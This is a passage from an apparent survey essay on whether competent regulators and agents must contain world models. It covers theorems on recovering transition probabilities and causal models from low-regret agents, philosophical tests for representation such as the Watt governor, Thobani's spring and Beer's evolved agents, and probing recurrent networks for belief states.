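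*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* looks instead at whether attributing beliefs unifies facts that nothing else unifies. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. Attributing a desire for food and beliefs about its location unifies them. By that standard, a thermostat is a poor candidate for having beliefs, because one mechanism explains everything it does.

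A high score on any of these measures would not show that the regulator has experiences. *From Maps to Metabolism* points out that nobody concludes that a thermostat is conscious.

Virgo and colleagues also consider removing the observer. One could study every possible boundary, goal and regulating set at once, or score the choices and keep the best. Or one could base the goal on biology by defining the good set as all the states in which the organism still exists. The goal would then depend on whether the animal survives instead of on a biologist's guess about what it is for. This would not determine what the animal believes, because the observer would still have to choose Q, and the lizard stays alive whether the observer treats it as knowing where it is or as having no idea.

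## Recovering a world model from an agent competent at many tasks

Virgo and colleagues let an observer choose which beliefs to attribute to a regulator. Since 2024, other researchers have proved theorems that leave the observer much less choice. They imagine setting one task after another for an agent that does well at many tasks, and calculate from its choices how its environment works. Anyone can then check the result against the environment. The agent needn't be optimal, but it must have low regret, meaning that its performance is close to the best achievable.

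The world model recovered in these theorems is a set of probabilities for what would follow from each action, or from each change to the environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that the term is still ambiguous and that people also use it for video generators and learned simulators.

### An agent that hears about changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that is told how its environment has been altered, but not the effects of the alteration, before it makes a single decision. The model they recover is a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a diagram of which variables affect which and the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes.

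Suppose a machine's fault is a cracked bearing, and cracked bearings tend to occur with worn belts. A worn belt might strain the bearing until it cracks, or a cracked bearing might wear out the belt. Records of how often the two occur together can't show which. The agent must stop the machine or let it run. As before, a needless stop has a loss of 3 and a missed fault a loss of 7, so the agent should stop the machine when the probability of a fault is above 0.3. It can't inspect the machine, but it hears that a mechanic fitted a worn belt last month. This news is relevant to the decision if wear causes cracks, but not if cracks cause wear.

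An observer can find the exact probability by varying what the agent is told. Suppose the agent hears that the mechanic fitted a worn belt with probability q, and otherwise fitted a sound bearing. If p is the probability of a fault after someone fits a worn belt, the overall probability of a fault is qp. If the agent lets the machine run when q is below 0.5 and stops it when q is higher, then 0.5p must equal 0.3, the fault probability at which it switches, so p = 0.6. If the agent switches at q = 0.75 when told about a new belt instead, the corresponding probability is 0.4, so the belt affects the bearing.

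Richens and Everitt prove that this method works in general. If the agent chooses optimally after every such change and every random mixture of changes, its choices determine the whole causal network for the variables that directly or indirectly affect its utility. If its regret is at most δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ while δ is small, and weak causal links may go undetected. Conversely, someone with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions after any of these changes. Richens and Everitt therefore call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model.

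The observer must know the utility function and the list of variables. The theorem also has exceptions, but only when the environment's parameters coincide exactly. For example, if one variable changes only the spread of another, and the agent's expected utility depends only on the average, the observer cannot detect the connection from the agent's choices. A more serious restriction is that the agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its utility. This fits a one-off decision about a machine but excludes most control over time. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan removed this restriction in 2025.

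Richens and Everitt describe their result as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. It avoids the older theorem's worst problem because they assume no single policy is best in every environment, so a constant policy can't satisfy the conditions. But it applies to far fewer regulators. It excludes a thermostat, for example, because a thermostat has no input for information about changes in its environment or their probabilities.

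### Goals with several steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment has finitely many states, and action r in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′|s,r). The agent observes the state and can eventually get from any state to any other. The last condition excludes irreversible events such as death, which matter a great deal to a brain that regulates to keep its owner alive.

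Here a world model is an estimate of every P(s′|s,r) with bounded error. The objection from reinforcement learning to Conant and Ashby's function h was that it gave only one action for each state and no outcomes. This world model avoids that objection because it gives the probabilities of outcomes, even for actions the agent would never choose.

A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues build larger goals by putting simple ones in sequence and by offering alternatives. A maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine through a fixed sequence of steps or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. An agent has regret δ up to depth n if, for every goal of that depth or less, its probability of success is at least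 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability.

The query that reveals a probability is a goal with two alternatives. Suppose a button lights a boiler with probability 0.7, which the observer doesn't know. The agent can succeed in either of two ways:

- It rings a bell first, then tries the button ten times, and at most k of the attempts work.
- It blows a whistle first, then tries the button ten times, and more than k of the attempts work.

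The agent can't influence how many attempts work, so it should choose the likelier alternative.

| k | At most k work | More than k work | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | whistle |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | whistle |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | bell |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | bell |

A perfect agent switches from the whistle to the bell when the observer raises k to 7. Dividing 7 by ten gives an estimate of 0.7. The observer needs only the agent's first action for each goal and never has to watch the button being pressed.

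An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly wrong value of k. Ringing the bell at k = 6 would succeed with probability 0.35 instead of 0.65, a regret of 0.46, and blowing the whistle at k = 7 would have a regret of 0.38. An agent whose regret is below 0.38 must therefore switch at 7. An agent with a regret of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate would lie between 0.6 and 0.8.

For a transition with probability p, the general bound is

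|estimate − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

A query with ten attempts has a depth of 21, since each attempt takes two steps and the signal takes one. For the boiler and a regret of 0.5, the bound is 0.20 with ten attempts and 0.02 with a thousand. Even an agent that succeeds a tenth as often as it could (δ = 0.9) reveals the probability to within 0.05 if it can handle a thousand attempts. With that many attempts, almost every value of k is far from the expected 700, so one alternative is almost certain to succeed and the other is almost certain to fail, and even a poor agent must avoid the one likely to fail.

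The bound is weaker for rare events. If an action causes an explosion one time in a thousand, then with a regret of 0.5 and a thousand attempts, the bound allows an error of 0.0014. That is larger than the probability of an explosion, so the agent could behave as if explosions never happened.

The recovered model also lacks some causal knowledge. If each state records the condition of both the belt and the bearing, the agent needs only the probabilities of the next combination, and these may be the same whichever part damages the other. An agent can therefore be good at every goal in one environment without the knowledge it would need to cope with changes to that environment. Nayebi proves that the transition probabilities also don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose each of two buttons turns on a light half the time. A hidden coin toss might decide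 whether the light works or which button works. After one button turns on the light, only the first possibility implies that the other would have too, but the transition probabilities are the same in both cases.

### Why an agent that looks one step ahead escapes

Richens and colleagues also prove that perfect performance on one-step goals reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability. To light the boiler at the next step, an agent only needs to know which button is most likely to work. It chooses the same button whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.2 and 0.1. The proof uses an extreme case in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is optimal in that case, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probabilities.

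They conclude that world models become necessary only for goals with several steps, but the length of the goal matters only because it allows finer comparisons. A query with one attempt tests whether the button's probability is above one half, while a query with ten attempts tests it against about ten different thresholds. The thresholds for ordinary and rush jobs served the same purpose in Wentworth's theorem about memory. Nayebi gets the same information from a one-step prediction by offering the agent a choice between betting on the prediction and entering a lottery with known odds. An agent that never looked more than one step ahead would also reveal its probabilities if it chose well among such bets.

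### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents on each of eleven amounts of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps. They then applied a simpler query, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures, and the observer varies the length of one run.

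| Steps of experience | Mean error at depth 10 | Mean error at depth 100 | Mean error at depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The method still recovered the probabilities fairly well, and as agents became able to handle longer goals, the errors shrank at about the rate the theorem would suggest. This is encouraging because a real agent is likely to fail completely at something.

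However, these agents already had explicit models, since each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them. The errors that remain at great depth are about the size expected in those estimates. Ten thousand random steps give roughly 100 trials of each action in each state, and an estimate based on 100 trials of an event with probability 0.2 is off by about 0.03 on average. The query apparently recovered the agent's own model, including its mistakes. The experiment is good evidence that the extraction works, but it doesn't test whether an agent built without a model acquires one.

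### Average regret and hidden states

The theorem assumes that the agent observes the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes both assumptions and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to compute a model. According to Nayebi, this extension still requires the goals to be fully observable.

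Nayebi's own theorems replace the limit on regret for every goal with a limit on average regret, and they reduce prediction to betting. Given a history of observations, a test specifies some actions and asks whether a certain observation will follow. The agent bets yes or no. If the probability of "yes" is ½ + m or ½ − m, the better bet wins with probability ½ + m and the worse one with probability ½ − m. An agent that makes the worse bet with probability w therefore has a regret of

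δ = w · 4m/(1 + 2m)

When the better bet wins 90% of the time, m = 0.4 and the regret is 0.89w. An average regret of 0.05 on such bets means the agent bets wrongly at most 5.6% of the time. When the better bet wins only 51% of the time, the regret is 0.04w, so the agent can bet at random and still have almost no regret.

Nayebi defines a predictive world model as any internal mechanism that is enough to determine or approximate the probabilities of the tests, and concludes that low regret selects for one. But the mathematics shows only that the agent usually makes the right bet when the odds clearly favour one side. This is a claim about behaviour, and little more than a restatement of low regret. Nayebi also proves that even perfect yes-or-no bets can fail to reveal the probabilities. For example, if the next observation will show whether a machine is faulty, an agent should bet on a fault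 whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9.

The observer can solve this problem by offering the agent ten lotteries in turn, each as a replacement for its bet, with winning probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An agent that prefers its bet to exactly seven of the lotteries puts the probability at about 0.7. With K lotteries and an average regret of δ, the mean squared error of this estimate is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.05 for a perfect agent, but an average regret of only 0.01 raises this limit to 0.15.

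Averaging also means that longer goals no longer remove every error. When the agent observes the whole state, Nayebi's bound includes a term that is proportional to average regret and does not depend on goal length. For example, an agent might know nothing about one transition in twenty and still have an average regret of 0.05.

Nayebi's theorem about memory comes closer to a structural claim. Suppose a fault has probability 0.9 after one history and 0.1 after another, but the agent's memory is the same after both. The agent must then bet the same way in both cases, so its average regret over the two is at least 0.44. If a tenth of its tests involve such indistinguishable histories, its average regret over all tests is at least 0.044. An agent with lower regret must therefore distinguish more of these histories in memory.

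The classical results about belief states showed what an agent can store to do well, but left open what it must store. This theorem shows that its memory must preserve the distinctions its tests require. It doesn't say what form those distinctions take, and a complete log of the past preserves them all. Nayebi shows that if two agents with vanishing regret store only the distinctions their tests require, their memories must be the same up to relabelling. As in Wentworth's theorem about stored beliefs, this conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that memory is minimal. Nayebi also stresses that all these results are relative to the tasks, since no theorem can show that an agent must make a distinction its goals never test.

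### An agent that must work out where it is

The agent in the causal theorem is told what has changed. Yamin and colleagues instead study an agent that knows its goal but not which of several versions of the environment, or "domains", it is in. It has to infer the domain from what happens and keep it in memory.

Their first theorem concerns two domains that require different actions in the same state for the same goal. As with Nayebi's merged histories, an agent whose memory is the same in both can't do well in both. Suppose a near-optimal agent always reaches this state, the right actions are better than the others by at least g, and future rewards count as much as present ones. If the agent's expected loss is at most ε in each domain, then

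TV ≥ 1 − 2ε/g

where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of its memory in the two domains. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. When ε is a tenth of g, the distance must be at least 0.8. The full theorem also allows for discounting and for agents that only sometimes reach the state.

Yamin and colleagues illustrate this with ForkWorld, a corridor that leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. In one domain the "up" and "down" actions work normally, and in the other they are swapped. An agent that picks an arm at random reaches its goal half the time. A network without memory succeeded only 19% of the time because it often hesitated at the fork until time ran out. Three networks with memory succeeded between 75% and 88% of the time. When these networks first reached the fork, a simple classifier couldn't tell the domain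 from their internal states. After they had tried an arm and come back, it identified the domain with at least 97% accuracy.

These results fit the idea behind the theorem, but ForkWorld doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem measures the agent's loss against the best policy for each domain, which takes the correct arm on its first visit to the fork. An ordinary agent can't infer the domain from its history on that first visit, so in at least one domain its average loss must be at least half the loss from a wrong turn. The theorem requires a smaller loss than that. The clear separation appears on later visits, which the best policies never make.

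Yamin and colleagues prove in their second theorem that one can decode the transition probabilities from memory. They assume that the memory is already enough to predict the values of a set of probe goals, each of which is the expected result of some test on the next state. If the memory predicts those values to within ε₁, and the probe goals match the chosen tests to within ε₂, the decoded distribution is accurate to within 2(ε₁ + ε₂) on those tests. Most of this conclusion is already in the assumption, since a memory that predicts the result of every such test contains the next-state distribution in another form. They acknowledge that good performance alone guarantees only the separation of domains.

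The decoder can also supply much of the model. In ForkWorld, a memory of one bit, "normal" or "swapped", would be enough for a decoder that already contained the rules for both domains. In the experiment, networks that performed better weren't clearly easier to decode. The most successful network with memory succeeded 88% of the time, but its decoder still mispredicted 33% of moves at the fork, compared with 47% for a guess that ignored memory. For a network that succeeded 75% of the time, the decoder reduced the error from 46% to 17%. With only eight training runs for each design, the difference in success could be due to chance.

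### From recoverable to represented

Richens and colleagues write that a capable agent "must have learned" a world model and that the model is encoded in its policy. This is a stronger claim than Virgo and colleagues' theorem supports. An observer can interpret a doorstop as having beliefs, but can't use the doorstop to recover the odds of lighting a boiler. Richens and colleagues draw a similar contrast with classical theorems that fit beliefs and utilities to an agent's choices. One can fit beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts completely at random, but they need not correspond to anything in its environment.

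Still, information recoverable from an agent's behaviour need not exist inside the agent as a model. An agent could have a table that lists the correct first action for each query, and a routine for carrying out the attempts. For the boiler, the table has "whistle" for values of k up to 6 and "bell" from 7 upwards. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so a table for ten-attempt queries needs about 20,000 rows. The proof works for this agent because it uses only the agent's answers to these queries.

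The table arguably stores 0.7 in an unusual notation, just as a count of alarms can stand for a probability, but the agent can't use that number for anything else. Given an ordinary goal that wasn't in the table, it couldn't turn the position of the switch into a plan. Richens and colleagues say that success at a set of simple tasks can imply enough knowledge to generalise to any task "in principle", but this agent can't generalise even though its table contains that knowledge.

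The theorem's full assumption is that the agent does well at every goal up to some depth, which makes a compact model a much more plausible explanation of its success than a table. But as with Altair's lookup tables, only a limit on the agent's size would exclude the table, and the theorem has none.

The agent must also answer each query before it can experiment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent can act intelligently by looking and responding instead of consulting a representation. Such an agent could press the boiler's button a few times and then choose between the bell and the whistle. The query rules this out because the agent's first action is its answer. If a task allows a trial first, the proof does not show that the agent must already have a model.

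Richens and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say their theorem proves that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. They also argue that a neural network's policy is a function of its activations (the values it computes as it runs), so the activations must encode the model. For any single goal, though, the activations need only determine one action. Recovering a probability takes many queries, so the information must be in whatever stays the same between them, such as the network's weights.

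They also offer a version of the theorem about the agent's own model of the world. If the agent does nearly as well as possible according to that model, the same queries recover it, whether or not it is true. This version is closer to what people usually mean by a belief, and it explains why the experiment recovered the agents' mistakes. But it assumes that the agent has a model.

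## What a mapping needs before it counts as a model

An agent that answers every query from a lookup table reveals the probabilities that govern its environment, but it can't use them for anything besides answering those queries. Under many of the definitions so far, it would still have a model, because they require only a suitable mapping between the regulator and its environment. People who accept all the mathematics disagree about whether such a mapping is enough, and Imran Thobani argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that it isn't.

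### A spring that meets the definition

A triviality argument shows that a definition covers things it plainly shouldn't. In response, one can give up the definition, give up the concept, or accept that the concept applies far more widely than people thought. Thobani wants to replace the definition of "model" because a stricter one seems to be available.

The 1970 theorem is easier to criticize because even a constant action counts as a model under it. In Thobani's example, a golf green slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole, and a regulator that always putts at 63 degrees counts as a model of where the hole is.

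The internal model principle requires more, since the controller must have a different state for each state of the outside world and must follow a rule of its own. Thobani's counterexample is the spring in a bicycle's front suspension. The outside world's state is the height of the ground under the front wheel and the next change in that height. Regulation is perfect when the ground is level. The ground might rise by 8 cm, then by 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 cm, and then stay level. If each height compresses the spring to a different length, the spring's states match the ground's states one to one, and they follow a rule because the ground's states do. The spring therefore meets the principle's definition of a model, and the principle's assumptions also hold.

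Height determines the spring's length only if the frame stays at a fixed level, because a spring that carries the same weight has the same length on a kerb as in the road. The example would work with a wheel that hangs by its spring from a fixed rail.

Thobani denies that the spring has a model of the ground, for two reasons. First, the spring makes no use of the match, which is a by-product of the ground pushing on it. Second, no one can run the spring separately from the ground. A rider could read the current height from the spring's length, but couldn't use the spring to work out the height a metre ahead.

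One could exclude the spring by requiring that the outside world stop affecting the controller once regulation is perfect. Thobani's counterexample is a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach, while a low one drags it down to the seabed. The rock then stays there, out of reach of later waves. It also contains a kind of clock, such as steady radioactive decay. Together, the rock's location and clock determine the height of the current wave.

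| | Even-numbered wave | Odd-numbered wave |
|---|---|---|
| Rock on the beach | high | low |
| Rock on the seabed | low | high |

Suppose we put all the rock's "high" states in one group and all its "low" states in another. The two groups match the two wave heights and alternate as the waves do, so the rock meets even the stricter definition.

Thobani also argues that nobody could use the rock to predict the waves, because the clock has infinitely many states, and a list of the states in a group would never end unless they had something in common. Here they do, since someone who can tell the time from the decay needs only to check whether the number of the wave is even. The objection works better for waves with a long and irregular pattern, because the rule for reading the rock would then have to contain the whole pattern. The rule would be the model, and the rock would supply only the time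 and the height of the first wave. With either kind of wave, the rock does nothing with the information.

Thobani therefore proposes that a system has a genuine model only if an agent uses variables in it to predict variables in the target and can exploit the mapping between them to succeed at some task. Whether something is a model then depends partly on who or what uses it. Thobani does not specify how far a model must be able to run without input, but suggests that less than complete independence may be enough, because requiring complete independence would exclude every controller that reacts to errors.

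### Accepting the spring, or adding conditions

One reply is to accept that springs and rocks have models, as Virgo and colleagues did with the doorstop. A commenter on *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* similarly concedes that the principle implies even rocks "learn" about their environment, because a rock's temperature is its inference about the temperature outside.

This position is consistent, but anyone who takes it can no longer use the theorems for their usual purpose. For example, Thobani cites a psychology paper by Seligman and colleagues that appeals to the 1970 theorem to claim that the brain must have a model. They mean a model that the brain can use to imagine possible futures, but the theorem doesn't show that the brain has one of those if a spring also counts as a model.

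Some enactivists place the model in the regulator's whole pattern of activity, including its actions over time, and don't think the model has to represent anything. Thobani replies that they need some other condition to exclude the spring. It is also hard to see how a model that exists in an animal's actions could let the animal consider an action without performing it, which is a common reason for wanting internal models.

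One could instead add conditions to the definition, but that would require a new theorem, which Thobani names as future work. Wentworth's theorem about memory is perhaps the closest so far, because its regulator has to use what it stores and the limit on memory rules out storing unused information. Even then, the memory may hold plans instead of predictions.

### The arms of Watt's governor

Other philosophers and roboticists have argued that some good regulators work without any model. Their best-known example is the Watt governor, with its two balls on spinning arms. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder contrasted it with an imaginary computer that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. The governor does the same job without following this sequence of steps, and van Gelder suggested that minds may be more like the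 governor than like the computer. *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (van Gelder, 1998) defends this view as an open empirical hypothesis and sums it up in the slogan that cognitive agents are dynamical systems.

The natural objection is that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. Van Gelder gave four arguments against this, and Bechtel (1998) answered each of them in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*.

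Van Gelder observed that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replied that they don't need to use the word. The flywheel's speed can't open or close a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into a form the valve's linkage could use. Bechtel thought that anyone who doesn't see this doesn't understand the device. Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between the arms' angle and the flywheel's speed isn't enough for representation. Bechtel agreed, but pointed out that the valve also uses the angle.

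Van Gelder then denied that there was even a correlation, because the arms lag behind the engine whenever its speed changes. The standard equation for the arms, which Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020) reproduce in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, shows how far he was right. If ψ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, l their length, Ω the speed of the spindle, g the acceleration due to gravity and c a friction constant, then

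ψ″ = Ω² sin ψ cos ψ − (g/l) sin ψ − cψ′

At a steady speed the arms stay at a constant angle, so Ω² = g/(l cos ψ). If the arms are half a metre long, 45° corresponds to about 50 turns a minute and 60° to about 60. But if the speed jumps from 50 to 60, the arms are still at 45° for a moment. An engineer could calculate the true speed from the angle together with the arms' velocity and acceleration, but the valve responds only to the angle. Bechtel answers that the angle misrepresents the speed for that moment, and that anything that can represent can also misrepresent.

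Van Gelder argued that the angle of the Watt governor's arms and the speed of the engine continuously determine each other, and that this relationship is too subtle for the idea of representation to describe. Bechtel saw no reason why one thing can't stand in for another while also changing it.

These replies are convincing, but they don't settle what the angle represents. In Baltieri and colleagues' equations, the engine runs steadily only when the torque from the steam, k cos ψ, equals the load. Each angle then corresponds to one load as well as one speed. If some of a factory's machines stop and the load falls from 0.71k to 0.5k, the angle settles at 60° instead of 45°, and the spindle at 60 turns a minute instead of 50. An observer could therefore take the angle to represent the load, just as the stored value of an integral controller can represent the sunshine. Watt's purpose is a reason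 to choose speed, but the governor would work in the same way whatever he had intended.

Hutson (2021), in *Representation in Dynamical Systems*, suggests that people resist calling the arms a representation because the arms push the valve shut instead of just carrying information to it. He proposes that something represents if one can separate its information from its physical form. For instance, an electric speed sensor and a motor could replace the arms. But they could also replace a bicycle's brake cable, so the proposal would count many things as representations.

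Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026), in *When does a control system compute?*, go further by arguing that every control system computes, including the governor. They say this explains the design of the governor's linkage and puts digital, mechanical and human controllers in a single class. They identify the user of the representation as the engine, acting as a proxy for the engineer who designed it, whereas Bechtel identifies the user as the valve. But a class that contains every controller can't explain why some regulators need more internal structure than others.

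Baltieri and colleagues wrote a probabilistic model of the engine as if from the governor's point of view, in which the arm angle is a noisy observation of a hidden state that returns to a target at a rate α. By treating the governor as minimising its prediction errors, they recovered the usual equation for an engine near its steady speed. To do this they had to assume that α is very large, so the governor's "estimate" settles on the target almost at once, whatever it observes. They conclude that the model belongs to the outside observer and that looking for it inside the governor would be a category mistake.

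In *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, Isaac argues that this debate relies too much on intuitions about very simple systems. He suggests comparing minds with the MONIAC, a hydraulic computer from 1949 in which water flowing between tanks stands for money flowing through an economy. Unlike the governor, the MONIAC can run with nothing attached to it, so economists could use it to test a policy before anyone adopted it.

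### Vehicles and evolved agents

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary machines with simple wiring. One has a light sensor and a motorised wheel on each side, and each sensor slows the wheel on its own side. If a lamp is to the left, the left wheel turns more slowly, so the vehicle steers left. It slows down as it gets closer and stops facing the lamp. Braitenberg gave such behaviour names like "love" and "fear", which showed how readily observers attribute minds to simple machines.

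The vehicle regulates its distance from the lamp, but no part of it stores the lamp's position. If someone covers the sensors, it drives straight ahead at full speed. The vehicle is still not a counterexample to Conant and Ashby's theorem, because they only require a model's action to be a function of the lamp's position, and the vehicle's is.

In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, Randall Beer studied a simulated agent that catches circular objects and avoids diamond-shaped ones. He evolved its nervous system with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and varies the best performers, so nobody designed the wiring. The agent moves from side to side beneath a falling object before settling under it or moving away, so what it senses depends on how it has just moved. Beer analysed the nervous system, body and environment together as one dynamical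 system.

This agent has internal states, so it isn't purely reactive like Braitenberg's vehicle. In 1999 Beer and a colleague also evolved agents for a task that requires short-term memory, in which the agent must orient itself to an object using information it no longer receives. *Evolution and Analysis of Minimally Cognitive Model Agents*, an overview of this research, says that cognitive scientists find a behaviour interesting partly because of how disconnected it is from what the agent senses at the time. Hutson argues that such behaviour requires representation, because the agent needs access to states that are not immediately available. He adds that Beer accepts the need for an internal state but doesn't equate it with a representation.

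### The thermostat that senses its own result

The commenter who brought up the room thermostat with Harwood concluded that the 1970 theorem does not cover any of control theory. Conant and Ashby had claimed that their proof also covers devices like the thermostat, although they had set out to consider regulators that sense the cause of a disturbance directly.

Harwood suggested imagining a process that repeats at every time step, in which the system keeps no memory of earlier outcomes. The regulator wouldn't need to observe Z, because it could predict Z from S. He said he was interested in applying the theorem to the theory of agents, not in making better thermostats.

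His suggestion doesn't fit a heated room, which keeps some of its warmth. We can still split the loop into steps by letting S include the present temperature and Z be the temperature a minute later, but Z then becomes part of S at the next step. The proof compares policies while holding the probabilities of the states fixed, whereas a policy that heats the room more often makes warm states more common. The policy with the lowest entropy at one step may therefore not have the lowest in the long run. The commenter is right about Conant and Ashby's theorem, although the results about belief states and the internal model principle do cover feedback over time.

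A thermostat may still have a model. Horsman and colleagues describe an old design with a coil made of two metals that expand by different amounts. As the room cools, the coil unwinds until its end touches a contact and turns the heater on. The position of the coil carries information about the temperature, and the switch uses it. The coil can also misrepresent the room's temperature. If someone puts a lamp beneath the thermostat, the coil bends as it would in a warm room, and the heater stays off even though the rest of the room is cold.

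### Four tests

The philosophical literature on representation suggests four tests for whether a state inside a regulator represents something outside it:

- *Carrying information.* The state varies reliably with its target, as the height of a mercury column does with temperature.
- *Being used.* Some process responds to the state in place of the target.
- *Being able to be wrong.* The state can occur when it shouldn't. This requires a standard of correctness, which Bechtel takes from what the state was designed or selected to do.
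- *Running without current input.* The state persists, or goes on changing as the target would, when the input stops.

A state can pass some of these tests and fail others. Bechtel repeats an argument from the philosopher Ruth Millikan about an instrument meant to detect radiation leaks. If there has never been a leak, all its alarms have been false and carry no information about leaks, but they still represent leaks. Bechtel also discusses cells in a frog's retina that fire when a small blob moves across its view. Researchers call them bug detectors because the frog then does what would catch an insect. If the cells fire at a moving pellet, that is an error if they represent bugs, but not if they represent blobs.

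The table applies the tests to the senses of "model" in the earlier theorems and to Thobani's proposal. "No" means that a regulator can meet the definition and still fail the test.

| Sense of "model" | Carries information | Is used | Can be wrong | Runs without input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action is a function of the state | no (constant action) | no (golf putter) | no | no |
| Input sense | yes | yes | no | no |
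| Belief sense | no (constant action) | no | no | no |
| Smallest memory that matches the posterior | yes | yes | partly (alarms can mislead) | partly (it lasts, but need not predict) |
| Internal model principle | yes, once regulation is perfect | no (rock) | no | no (spring) |
| Beliefs an observer attributes | no (doorstop) | no | only outside the regulating set | no |
| Information shared between programs | yes, between the programs | no | no | no |
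| Recoverable transition probabilities | yes | only in the tasks tested | yes | partly (the agent must choose before it can experiment) |
| Predictions an agent can use | yes | yes | yes | to some degree |

A particular regulator can pass tests that its definition doesn't guarantee. For example, the dial in the house with a four-period day passes all four: it matches the weather, controls the heating and cooling, can be out of step, and keeps moving correctly while it receives no error. The kitchen clock also keeps time without input, but nothing in the house uses it. Braitenberg's vehicle uses its sensor signals, but they stop as soon as someone covers the sensors.

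### What an experiment could decide

Bechtel and van Gelder agree on the governor's equations and would predict the same movements, so no measurement of a steam engine could settle whether the governor's arms "represent" the engine's speed. Thobani's disagreement with Virgo and colleagues about whether a doorstop can have a model is also verbal. But van Gelder's hypothesis about minds is about more than words if it implies that an animal can do certain things without an internal state that stands in for absent objects.

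An experimenter can test whether a regulator uses a state by changing the state and leaving its target alone. If someone lifts the governor's arms by hand, the valve closes and the engine slows down, although it wasn't running too fast. If someone stops the kitchen clock, the house stays just as comfortable.

Cutting off the input shows whether a state can run by itself. If a cyclist lifts the front wheel off the ground, the spring extends at once, and its length no longer depends on the height of the ground. If someone holds the dial's sensor reading at "comfortable", the dial still follows the daily cycle.

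A false input, like the lamp under the thermostat, can show that a regulator follows its internal state even when that state doesn't match the world. Whether that counts as a mistake depends on what the state is for, which the experiment can't establish. In the frog's case, a biologist might look for the state's purpose in how the retina evolved.

Simulated agents suit such experiments because a researcher can inspect and alter every part. According to Fitzpatrick, in *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, Beer suggested that careful analysis of his evolved agents could provide empirical data about the role of representation in cognitive behaviour. One could blank an agent's sensors while an object is still falling, or try to evolve an agent that catches circles just as well without any internal state. The task wouldn't require memory if such an agent succeeded, but if every attempt failed, that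 would be evidence that it does. Hutson and Beer could still disagree about whether to call the memory a representation.

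## Whether trained networks hold belief distributions

The machine with two alarms, like the house with two thermometers, could have a controller that looks up the best action in a four-row table or one that calculates the posterior. Suppose the second kind stores the probability of a fault in a register and stops the machine if it is above 0.3. Both controllers then have the same policy, so no theorem about behaviour can show which one is installed without an inspection of the controller's internals.

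An observer can decode the posterior from a device that never calculates it, so decoding can make a device seem to compute more than it does. For example, if each of the table's two input wires carries a 1 when its alarm rings and a 0 when it doesn't, the formula 0.06 + 0.44 × (sum of the two wires) gives the right probability of a fault in all four cases.

Two other tests do distinguish the controllers. The first checks whether the controller retains which alarm rang. The register contains 0.5 whichever alarm rings alone, so it loses that information, while the table's wires still carry it. The second test overwrites the stored probability. If someone writes 0.06 into the register while both alarms are ringing, the machine keeps running, but the table has no stored probability to overwrite. Researchers have applied versions of all three tests to neural networks, and a network that passes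 one can fail another.

### Decoding a belief

A recurrent network's only record of the past is its hidden state, a list of numbers it carries from each step to the next. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained such networks to estimate how much reward each action would eventually bring. In one task, the agent sees at the start of a corridor whether a treasure lies up or down from the crossroads at the far end, and must remember this until it gets there. At intervals during training, Lambrechts et al. estimated the mutual information between the hidden state and the exact belief distribution.

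With a corridor of length 50, information and reward rose together (a correlation of 0.82), and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. The best had about 6.5 bits, close to the limit of 6.67 for 102 equally likely states. But the effect of every move in this maze is certain, so the belief always assigns probability 1 to a single state. The 6.5 bits are therefore evidence only that the network tracks where it is, not that it represents uncertainty. In a version where the agent moves in a random direction 30% of the time, the correlation was 0.55 and the best networks had at least 4.5 bits.

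An agent that can recognise the crossroads needs to remember only one bit, up or down. The networks probably stored more because they had to estimate values as well as choose actions. Rewards in this task lose 2% of their value with each step of delay, so the right estimate depends on the agent's position even in the corridor, where the right move is always the same.

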